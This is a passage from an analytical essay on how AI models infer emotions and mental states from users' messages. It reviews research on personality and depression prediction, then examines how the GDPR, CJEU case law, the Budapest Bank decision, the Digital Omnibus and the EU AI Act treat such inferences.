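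The .72 may overstate how well the model infers personality. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people, first-year students and other local adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model can score well by recognising who is a firefighter. The main results pool all five groups, so they can't rule this out. Garg raised a similar objection to the probes on Llama-2.

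The questionnaire also limits how accurate any model can appear. It has two items per trait, and answers to the two openness items agreed poorly, with an internal consistency of .43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even flawless estimates of people's openness would correlate at only about .65 with such noisy scores, so some of the models' apparent errors come from the questionnaire.

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial models to score personality from spoken thoughts and daily video diaries, without training them for the task. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do, or better. The University of Michigan announced in *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* that AI may understand people even better than their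 close family and friends. The university later says on the same page that the study did not test AI against the judgements of friends or family. The comparison relied on benchmarks from other research.

Some of the same researchers then studied psychological difficulties. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults record about a minute of video a day for about two weeks. Six models, including GPT-5, rated the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The averages correlated with participants' daily self-reports at .42 for differences between people and .28 for day-to-day changes within a person. For negative emotion, the correlations were .61 and .43.

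This is the strongest result here for temporary states, and it took only about 15 entries of 120 words each. But participants were asked to describe the most significant event of the day, how they behaved and how they felt, so their entries already stated much of what the model scored. The employee's message is instead a request for help.

### Depression in 187,000 conversations

For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 ChatGPT conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each participant completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of these participants, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

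On average, 5.7 percent of these 195 people's ChatGPT conversations were about mental health, against 3.1 percent for the rest. They also wrote "I" and "me" more often, and held 14.2 percent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7 percent. Sehgal and colleagues point out that insomnia, loneliness, shift work or caring for somebody could each explain use at night, and that they cannot tell these apart from their data. The same caution applies to the sleepless employee, who might seem to fit this pattern.

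The researchers also tested whether language could identify individuals who scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms. Their best classifier counted categories of words in users' messages and had an AUROC of .591. If someone chose one person at random from those who scored 10 or more and one from those who scored lower, the classifier would rank the first person higher 59 percent of the time. At its standard setting, it found 48.7 percent of the people who scored 10 or more, and 34.1 percent of its flags were correct, compared with about a quarter if people were flagged at random. For these 766 people, it would produce roughly 280 flags, of which 95 would be right and 185 wrong, and it would miss 100 people with at least moderate symptoms.

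The classifier would do worse in a population with less depression. If one person in ten had symptoms at this level and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in seven would be correct. The problem is worse for rarer conditions, which is one reason suicide detection produces so many false alarms. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that prediction this weak cannot justify screening people's private histories without telling them. Their result is weaker evidence of what a large language model could do, because the classifier counts word categories and so cannot distinguish "I'm dying to see you" from a cry for help.

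### Matching the score without knowing the person

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, did use large language models, and on much more intimate material. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. The team used ten models that it could run on its own secure computers to predict the answers from that month's messages.

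Ding and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure combines three different questions: whether the prediction matches what the person reported, whether people who report more of something get higher predicted scores, and whether the available evidence can support the claim at all. The table gives their results on the first two questions, using the search method that worked best overall. Closeness is 100 percent when the predicted and reported scores are identical.

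| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness to reported score | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82% | .38 |
| Discrimination | 87% | .31 |
| Negative experiences with peers | 92% | .27 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 74% | .05 |
| Sense of belonging | 76% | .05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −.14 |
| Support from friends and followers | 69% | −.22 |
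| Problematic internet use | 74% | −.23 |

Closeness alone is a misleading measure of accuracy. Predictions of how much adolescents compared themselves with others were 83 percent close, but those who reported more comparison tended to get slightly lower predicted scores. The models gave almost everyone a middling score, with less than half the spread of the self-reported scores, so their predictions could be close without showing who compared themselves more.

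The team examined the models' written reasoning for 204 predictions. The models did best on questionnaire items about things that happen in messages, such as insults, exclusion or a conversation about self-harm. Even on these items, they could mistake one person's experience for another's. One model counted friends' disclosures towards a participant's total and predicted a score of 3.5 when the actual score was 0.

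The more revealing errors were about feelings. One model noted that a participant's friends listened and offered practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the participant had reported 0. Another took affectionate messages as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum score of 7 for someone who had reported 2. Missing evidence also led to errors. One model found no message linking social media to anxiety and predicted 0 for problematic social media use, but the participant had reported 3.33. In each case the model described the messages plausibly but drew a conclusion they could not support.

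The study shows that a model can have a month of someone's private conversations and still be unable to tell whether that person feels supported. It doesn't establish that models cannot detect depression, because it is small and most of its questionnaires measure social experience, not illness.

### The same dispute about faces

Psychologists who study facial expressions have argued over a similar gap between what is visible and what a person feels. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, and they may scowl when concentrating or hearing a bad joke, so the reviewers concluded that software cannot safely read an emotion from a face alone. Similar doubts appear in the EU AI Act's recitals.

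Other researchers see more regularity in facial expressions. Alan Cowen and colleagues reported in 2021 that 16 kinds of facial expression occurred in similar situations across about six million videos from 144 countries. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. It doesn't settle whether feelings can be inferred from video, because software identified the situations and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. Ding and colleagues found the models' mistakes by comparing the models' guesses with the participants' own answers.

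Text has an advantage over faces because people can write down what they feel, so a system that reads "I'm terrified of losing this job" has little to infer about the writer's emotions.

### What newer models and longer histories can fix

These studies used older or more limited models, so it would be rash to treat .38 or .591 as an upper limit. Ding and colleagues needed models that would run on their own computers and expose their reasoning, Sehgal and colleagues' classifier only counted words, and Peters and colleagues used GPT-4. None of the studies gave the strongest models of late 2026 months of a person's chats and checked the results against a sound measure.

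Better methods have already reduced some of the errors. When Ding and colleagues searched for phrases teenagers might write instead of the questionnaire's wording, exact predictions about negative peer experiences rose from 62 to 75 percent. A stronger model should also keep better track of who said what about whom. A longer history, unlike a single message, could show whether the employee always writes at three in the morning or has only just started.

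Newer models and more text do not always improve predictions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) added GPT-5 mini to their interview test in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, but the best correlation stayed at .27. In the original test, correlations were highest when the model read about 1,000 words of an interview, and reading the whole transcript increased some of its errors. In Ding and colleagues' study, better search moved predictions of social support slightly further from the reported scores. The models had more supportive messages to read, but the messages still didn't show whether the participant felt supported.

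That last problem differs from the others because no amount of skill can recover a fact that the text does not contain or imply. Tests of whether models understand other minds can obscure this. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which GPT-4 did about as well as adults at explaining sarcasm and white lies in short stories. The writer of such a story includes everything the reader needs to answer, but the employee had no reason to do so. An assistant with memory can drop its guess about insomnia if the employee mentions a newborn baby next week, but three more months of work emails that never mention the baby may not change the guess.

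For some states, the person's own judgement is also part of what the researcher wants to measure. Whether support felt adequate depends on the person who received it, so a model's inference cannot override their answer, even if the model has read every message. Questionnaires are still imperfect, because people forget things and misread questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could describe what it has seen and ask the person about it. For example, it could point out a run of late-night messages and ask whether social media had affected the person's sleep. The researchers have not tested this idea. In the employee's case, the system would ask what has been keeping them awake, and they could answer briefly or ignore the question.

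## The Budapest Bank decision and what the GDPR covers

For more than three years, Budapest Bank used software to estimate how its customers felt without asking or telling them. The bank recorded every call to its customer service line. Each night, the software analysed the new recordings, picked out keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff used the ranking to decide whom to ring back. The results stayed in the system with the recordings for 45 days.

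Hungary's data protection authority ruled against the bank on 8 February 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published the authority's summary of the case as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The authority had learned of the software during another procedure and investigated on its own initiative. The investigation covered May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to September 2021, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

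The bank wanted to prevent complaints, monitor call quality and rate its staff's work, according to another law firm, CMS, in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. A customer's angry tone could therefore also affect how the bank judged the employee who took the call.

### What the bank did wrong

The bank told customers nothing about the emotional analysis. Even a customer who found out could not have opted out, because the bank had built no technical way to exclude anyone, and it knew this when it planned the system.

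The bank had, however, written an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before a company starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. In it, the bank acknowledged that its software did this. The bank had also written an assessment of its legitimate interests, the legal ground on which a company may process data without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Neither document reduced any risk in practice, because the safeguards they described, such as informing customers and letting them object, did not exist.

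The authority found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotional states and gave it 60 days to make any continued processing comply with the GDPR. It fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 in the EDPB summary. CMS later listed this as the highest GDPR fine in Hungary.

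The authority did not include inaccuracy among the bank's breaches. It warned that the results of AI analysis are hard to confirm and may be biased, but its case would have been just as strong if the software had recognised anger perfectly. In Horiuchi's terms, the decision covers the success pathway as well as the error pathway.

The breaches also do not include Article 9, the provision on special-category data, although a voice can identify its owner. This is probably because Article 9 protects biometric data only when a company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", and Budapest Bank used its software to estimate callers' anger rather than to identify them. (The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition.) Anger at a bank is also not a health condition, so the scores were ordinary personal data. The case shows that the rules for ordinary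 personal data can be enough to stop a company from inferring emotions, at least when it does so in secret.

### Whether a wrong conclusion is personal data

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) left companies little room to argue that an incorrect guess about a customer is not information about that customer. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book examination four times and wanted to see his marked script. The examining body refused, saying the script contained no personal data.

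The Court disagreed, and held that the examiner's comments were personal data too. Personal data covers subjective information "in the form of opinions and assessments", as long as it relates to the person, meaning that its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments met all three tests, because they described Nowak's performance, were meant to evaluate him and could affect his career. The Court was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR defines personal data in almost the same words.

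An assistant's note that the sleepless employee is "afraid of dismissal" is an assessment of this kind, even if the model has no information identifying the employee. The examiner marking Nowak's script did not need to know his name, because the examining body could match the script to him through a number. The same reasoning applies to a company that can match a conversation to an account.

An earlier case, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), points the other way. People who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal documents in which officials had analysed their applications. The CJEU held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. EU Law Analysis (2014) explains that the Court regarded the analysis as information about how the authority had assessed and applied the law. The summary in the European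 Database of Asylum Law adds the practical reason that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy the way they can check a date of birth.

A company could cite this case to argue that a model's written reasoning is analysis, not data. The argument is weak for a note like "possible burnout, maybe insomnia", because that is a claim about the employee, who is better placed than anyone to check it. The argument is stronger for reasoning about the company's own rules, such as whether its policy calls for a helpline banner at a given level of risk, but one paragraph of reasoning can easily contain both.

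Nowak's case is less helpful to a user who wants a wrong conclusion corrected. The Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data was collected. A candidate cannot use data protection law to correct wrong exam answers, because the errors show what the candidate knew at the time. The Court's examples of inaccuracy are clerical errors rather than bad judgments by the examiner: two candidates' scripts get mixed up, pages go missing, or a comment fails to record what the examiner thought.

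A company could therefore say that "possible mood disorder" accurately records its model's inference. The user's best reply also relies on purpose. Unlike an examiner's comment, which exists to record a judgement, a stored memory is meant to inform the assistant about the user. If the user has a newborn baby and no disorder, the memory fails at that purpose. The Court's reasoning supports this reply but does not settle the point.

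### Why "depressed" has more protection than "anxious"

Under the GDPR, data concerning health is personal data about a person's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. Article 9 forbids companies from processing it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A company's legitimate interests are not an exception. For many commercial uses, then, whether an inference counts as health data decides whether the company has to ask the user first.

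"Has depression" names an illness and falls within the GDPR's definition of health data, while "is anxious about losing a job" describes a normal reaction to a bad week at work and probably falls outside it. Ienca and Malgieri identified this difficulty with emotions inferred from text, and the Hungarian decision is consistent with their view. But the boundary is less clear than these examples suggest, because one anxious evening reveals little about anyone's health, whereas a daily anxiety score kept for three months looks a lot like monitoring a symptom.

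The CJEU has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it considered a Lithuanian law that required public officials and the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare private interests, some of which a commission published online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner, and a reader could usually infer sexual orientation from the name. The Court held that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information (quoted in the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*). In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

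These rulings leave it unclear how the law treats the employee's message. A reader can deduce sexual orientation almost certainly from a partner's name, but three nights without sleep can have many explanations, most of them unrelated to illness. If Article 9 covered every text from which a system could make a weak guess about health, it would cover most personal conversation, and an assistant would need explicit consent to correct the spelling in it. But if it covered only diagnoses, a company could store "low mood, poor sleep, active at 3 a.m." and use that record exactly as it would use "depressed".

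A workable line would depend on whether the company draws a conclusion about health. An assistant that reads about the three nights to draft an email draws none, but if a classifier labels the same text "depression risk: high", the company has created a claim about the employee's health, whatever it calls the label. No court has adopted this line for chatbots, but it fits the existing rulings better than one based on vocabulary, because the Lithuanian declarations contained no sensitive words.

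### The employee's email in six places

The table shows how these rules apply to the six places where a conclusion about the employee could exist, assuming the company can link the conversation to an identifiable person.

| Place | Example | Personal data? | Special-category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | A pattern that tracks fear | Disputed | Disputed |
| Written reasoning | "Possible burnout, maybe insomnia" | Yes | Probably, because insomnia is a health condition |
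| Reply | "You sound exhausted and worried" | Yes | Probably not |
| Classifier score | A high score for suicide risk | Yes | Probably |
| Stored memory | "Afraid of losing their job" | Yes | Probably not, but "possible mood disorder" would be |
| Notice to a friend | The user may have discussed self-harm | Yes | Probably |

It is difficult to decide whether activations count as personal data. The argument for excluding them is that an activation is not a conclusion until it is decoded, so the personal data is created only when someone applies a probe.

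The argument for treating a model's activations as personal data is that the GDPR covers "any information" and does not require it to be readable by a human. A compressed or encrypted medical file is still personal data for the hospital that can open it. Similarly, the company behind an assistant has the activations, the model and the account details. It may not need a probe, because it can prompt the model to describe the user's mood.

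The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 addresses a related question, whether a trained model contains personal data about the people in its training data. The EDPB concluded that such a model is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting those people's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion covers a model's parameters, which training produces, and not the activations that a user's message produces. But a company that kept the activations from a conversation would struggle to pass the same test, because it would have everything it needed to extract the user's mood from them.

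Nowak's case also supports including activations, since information can relate to a person through its effect alone. If a pattern that tracks fear changes the draft the employee receives, it affects the employee whether or not anyone decodes it. The argument for treating activations as personal data is therefore strong when a company stores them or when they demonstrably change the reply, and much weaker when they change nothing and nobody could look them up afterwards.

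The GDPR applies to the computation of activations from the employee's message whether or not the activations are themselves personal data, because the message is personal data and the computation is an automated operation on it. The status of the activations matters mainly for rights over the activations themselves, such as the right to a copy. A copy would be useless to the employee unless the company decoded it, and the company would then be drawing conclusions about the employee that it might never have drawn otherwise.

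### What the company would owe the employee

A company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, which covers an assistant reading an employee's message to provide the service the employee asked for. A lasting profile of the employee's moods is not necessary for drafting an email. For that, the company would need consent, or a legitimate interest that the profile is necessary to pursue and that the employee's interests do not outweigh. Budapest Bank did not meet this requirement. It also breached the rule on reusing data for a new purpose, because customers had called about their accounts and the bank used the calls to measure their emotions. An assistant's developer would have the same problem if it used the email to decide when to advertise sleeping pills.

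The right of access would let the employee ask for a copy of the company's conclusions about them. In Nowak's case, the CJEU treated access as how people check whether data about them is correct and lawfully processed. The right therefore covers more than a settings page shows, which matters for products such as ChatGPT, whose visible memory summary leaves things out.

An employee who found "possible mood disorder" in the copy could ask the company to correct or erase it, and to restrict its use during the dispute. The GDPR also allows people to complete a record with their own statement. That might suit a disputed inference well, since the company could keep its estimate next to "the user says that a new baby is keeping them awake". But to check an entry, a company has to know whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it, and stored memories do not always show which.

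If the company relies on its legitimate interests, the employee can object, and the company has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it always has to stop. The Hungarian decision shows that a company has to build a way to stop before anyone objects. This is easy enough for a stored memory or a separate classifier, but nobody knows how to do it reliably for a mood that a model represents while reading. Yan and colleagues had only partial success with demographic attributes.

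Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, but only when a decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A gentler reply would not qualify. The Hungarian authority did not assess Budapest Bank under Article 22, because the software made no direct decisions and only gave staff a basis for making them. The article also does not apply when a human reviewer makes a real judgement, so it probably would not cover a notice sent to a friend after trained reviewers had approved it.

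The CJEU has since extended the GDPR's rule on automated decisions somewhat. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells "emotionally unstable" scores to employers might be making automated decisions about applicants, even if an employee signs each rejection. Most of what an assistant infers has no such consequence, so users' protection has to come from the other rules.

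### Two proposals for inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the GDPR protects inferences about people less well than the data they provide. People can often see and correct what they told a company but have little power over what it inferred from that data. Wachter and Mittelstadt rely partly on the two CJEU cases about the residence permits and the examination script.

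Their remedy is a new right covering high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or could damage a reputation, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

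The depression classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested would fail on reliability, because about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. A company that wanted to sell the employee sleeping pills would have trouble on the other points even with a perfect classifier. The proposal therefore covers both accurate and inaccurate inferences.

One objection is that the GDPR already contains most of this, since Budapest Bank had to justify its purpose and weigh its interests, and the authority stopped it without any new right. But the bank made the authority's task easy by not telling customers about the analysis. If it had told them and offered an opt-out, the authority would have had much less to object to, and might never have considered whether tone of voice is an acceptable basis for judging a customer. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require the company to answer that question in every high-risk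 case.

Proving reliability is a bigger problem. To show that it can detect depression from chats, a company needs to know which of its users are depressed, so it has to collect questionnaires or medical records from some of them. A right meant to limit sensitive inferences would then give companies a reason to gather more sensitive data. Independent studies could supply some of the evidence, but their results may not hold for a different product with different users.

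Ienca and Malgieri define mental data as any data that can be organised and processed to infer a person's mental states, which would include the employee's email. They examine whether the GDPR protects this data adequately and recommend a dedicated Mental Data Protection Impact Assessment, in which a company would have to assess the particular risks of inferring what people think and feel.

The definition's main weakness is its breadth. Almost anything a person writes allows some inference about their mind, so a law that gave all mental data the protection of health data would protect a shopping list as strictly as a psychiatric file. An impact assessment avoids some of this problem because it can vary with the risk. But Budapest Bank wrote an impact assessment that correctly identified a high risk, and carried on anyway. A more specialised assessment would not have stopped the bank, though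 it might have helped the authority, which used the bank's own assessment as evidence against it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An earlier, leaked draft would have limited the stricter rules to data that "directly reveals" health, religion or another protected characteristic, which would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling. The rules would still have covered a user's statement "I have depression", but no longer months of late-night messages from which a company could infer depression. The Commission dropped this change from its official proposal.

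The official proposal did include a narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, opposed the new definition from February 2026. A Council draft also left out the Commission's changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

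In April, EU governments rejected an article that would have let companies train AI models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 includes a version of that article, while keeping the existing definition of personal data.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new article covers the operation of AI systems as well as their development, so a company could cite it for what an assistant does with the employee's message and not only for training. The company would still have to weigh its interests against the employee's. The employee would also benefit from a broader right to object, which would apply to all AI processing of personal data, whatever its legal basis. At present, a company that relies on a contract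 does not have to offer this right.

The text treats special-category data more strictly. Such data may remain in training data only incidentally, which would hardly cover labels a company deliberately created to mark users as depressed. A company that finds special-category data in its training data has to delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company has to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

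Under another new article, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person. If an assistant's developer gave a research firm mood scores under code numbers, the firm might have no GDPR duties towards the employee, although the developer still would. Those duties would apply to the firm if it passed the scores to somebody who could identify the employee. Cornelißen also notes that companies could more easily refuse access requests they consider unfounded or excessive, which would matter to anyone trying to find out what an assistant has concluded about them.

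Critics and supporters disagree about how much this changes. Many companies already rely on legitimate interest to train AI, so the new article would partly confirm existing practice. The privacy organisation noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the article creates "massive loopholes for AI". Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Rudl attributes Germany's discontent to other matters in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), including the cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

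None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and in October Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks in Parliament had paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. Until the institutions agree on a text, the present GDPR and the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 apply to the employee's email.

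## The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

The GDPR applies to a company's conclusion about the employee whether the company drew it from their words, their voice or their face. The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, however, cover only systems that use biometric data, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, exclude written text from that category. The rules therefore apply if an assistant works out from the employee's shaking voice that they are afraid of dismissal, but not if it works this out from a typed message. An employer who used the voice-based system could be breaking the law.

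The guidelines are not binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as an emotion recognition system

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose of identifying ..." from a person's biometric data. Because the definition refers to a purpose, a system can meet it without working. Software sold to detect anger qualifies even if it only detects loud speech. According to the European Commission, software identifies an emotion when it matches a voice or face to a pattern that somebody programmed in, and infers one when it deduces the emotion by other means, such as machine learning, as a language model does.

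Recital 18, part of the Act's introductory explanation, lists emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction. The European Commission adds that a company cannot avoid the rules by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude". The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a driver who is falling asleep is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes software that only registers an obvious expression. Software that counts how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile is therefore excluded, but software that infers from the smiles that they are happy is recognising emotions.

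Biometric data includes the way a person moves as well as features such as the face. The guidelines mention gait, voice, keystrokes, eye movements, heartbeat and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity. They exclude software that infers emotions from written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". They also exclude any system that infers emotions from data that is not biometric, which would cover the text of a private message to an assistant, even though such a message is more revealing than an article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) extend the exclusion to stylometry, the analysis of a person's writing habits.

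The exclusion of written text is debatable, because a habit of writing short, clipped sentences is as much a behavioural characteristic as pausing between keys. The Commission's distinction seems to depend on the body, since an employee's finger movements on the keyboard can be biometric data but the words they type cannot.

### A ban, a list of duties and a notice

The Act regulates emotion recognition in three ways, with different starting dates.

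| Provision | Where it applies | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Work and education | Prohibits inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Wherever emotion recognition is legal, except some law enforcement | Requires the organisation using the system to tell people | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III, point 1(c) | Outside work and education, and in the medical and safety exceptions | Makes the system high-risk | 2 December 2027 |

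According to the European Commission, the ban applies in offices, schools, shops, cars and online workspaces, and protects employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. Someone may choose to use a language app that reads their emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

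The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general monitoring of stress or well-being. An employer could not justify a system for detecting burnout or depression by claiming that it benefits employees' health. An employer could use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee, or to measure anxiety where stress might put a worker in danger from machinery or chemicals, but could not reuse those measurements to judge the person's work. The guidelines also allow some uses in training, such as a call-centre worker practising with the software, if the results never reach human resources or affect the person's job.

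Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal under the AI Act but high-risk. The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name (the provider) will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's draft gives examples such as police body cameras that flag aggressive posture, cameras that watch for anger in a concert crowd, and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt from high-risk status because they perform only minor tasks, but the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which will exclude most software that assigns moods to individuals.

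These examples may still change. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* dates from May 2026, and the public consultation was due to end on 23 July.

The Act's high-risk duties for emotion recognition were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by sixteen months. This amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026.

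The amendment left the ban in force and changed little in Article 50. The European Parliament lists only one later date for that article, which applies to companies that must mark AI-generated content and whose systems were already on the market. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) detail that duty, which falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, by the time they are first exposed. The duty also applies when the analysis happens afterwards, as it did each night at Budapest Bank. A notice at a door or a message before a game starts can be enough. The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is there, although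 the GDPR does. Police and other authorities need not give notice if the law permits them, with safeguards, to use the system to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

A shop that uses cameras to guess its customers' moods has to tell them, but the high-risk rules do not require anyone to show that the guesses are accurate until December 2027. Telling customers is not enough to make the system legal, because the shop must also comply with the GDPR, which Budapest Bank failed to do.

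Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7 percent of global annual turnover. The maximum for breaching Article 50 duties or high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the same figure for breaches of the Article 50 duty to mark AI-generated content.

### The employee's message, typed and spoken

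Suppose the employee sends the same two sentences in four ways, and each time the assistant concludes that the employee is anxious and afraid of dismissal. The table follows the Commission's reading of the Act and assumes that no medical or safety exception applies.

| How the assistant reaches its conclusion | Consumer assistant | Employer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| From the typed words | Outside the rules | Outside the ban |
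| From a transcript of the spoken words | Probably outside the rules | Probably outside the ban |
| From the tone of voice | High-risk, and the user has to be told | Prohibited |
| From the timing of the keystrokes | High-risk, and the user has to be told | Prohibited |

In its 2026 draft, the European Commission notes that the Act does not specifically classify AI companions that work through language as high-risk. But it adds that a companion might be high-risk if its developer intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls.

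A spoken message is harder to classify because speech carries both words and tone. An older kind of voice assistant converts speech to text and passes it to a language model without the employee's tone of voice. The model bases its conclusion on the words alone, and it would be odd to treat them differently from typed words. Other assistants process the sound directly. If the developer designed one of these to respond to the user's mood, it is an emotion recognition system. If the developer only wanted it to understand speech, but it happens to respond more gently to people who sound upset, it is unclear whether it meets the definition, which refers to the system's purpose.

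This distinction creates an obvious way around the ban. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats it as illegal for an employer to infer emotions from the voices and images in its team's video calls. But the employer could transcribe the calls automatically and run sentiment analysis on the transcripts. A court might object that a transcript also results from technical processing of a voice. The Commission does not discuss this objection, and its general exclusion of text favours the employer.

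The Act treats the timing of a person's keystrokes differently from the words they type, although a web page or phone app can record both. Software that used long pauses and repeated deletions to conclude that an employee was anxious would count as emotion recognition under the Act. It would not count if it relied only on the words "so I don't lose the job", although they are much better evidence of anxiety. A company could therefore comply by discarding the timing and keeping the conclusion it drew from the words.

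The duty to give this notice can fall only on the company behind the assistant, because the employee is not a deployer when using an assistant for personal purposes. That company is a provider, and the European Commission accepts in its Article 50 guidelines that a provider can also be a deployer. One of its examples is a computer game that tells players, before it starts, that it records their faces to capture their emotions. By analogy, the developer of a voice assistant that reads moods should tell users about this before their first conversation.

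A consumer assistant that used what it infers about a user's emotions to sell something would not fall under Article 5(1)(f), because the European Commission says that ban does not cover advertising based on customers' keystrokes or voice messages. The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might apply instead.

The Commission's guidelines prohibit an employer from using a digital assistant to measure anxiety from employees' stress levels, except where stress creates a specific danger. On the Commission's reading, however, the ban does not apply if an employee types a message into a company chatbot that labels them "afraid of dismissal" and forwards the label to their manager, because typed text is not biometric data. The GDPR would still be a serious obstacle. The chatbot might also be high-risk from December 2027 under a separate entry in Annex III,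 which covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, whether or not they use biometric data. High-risk systems are legal, though, if the companies involved meet their duties.

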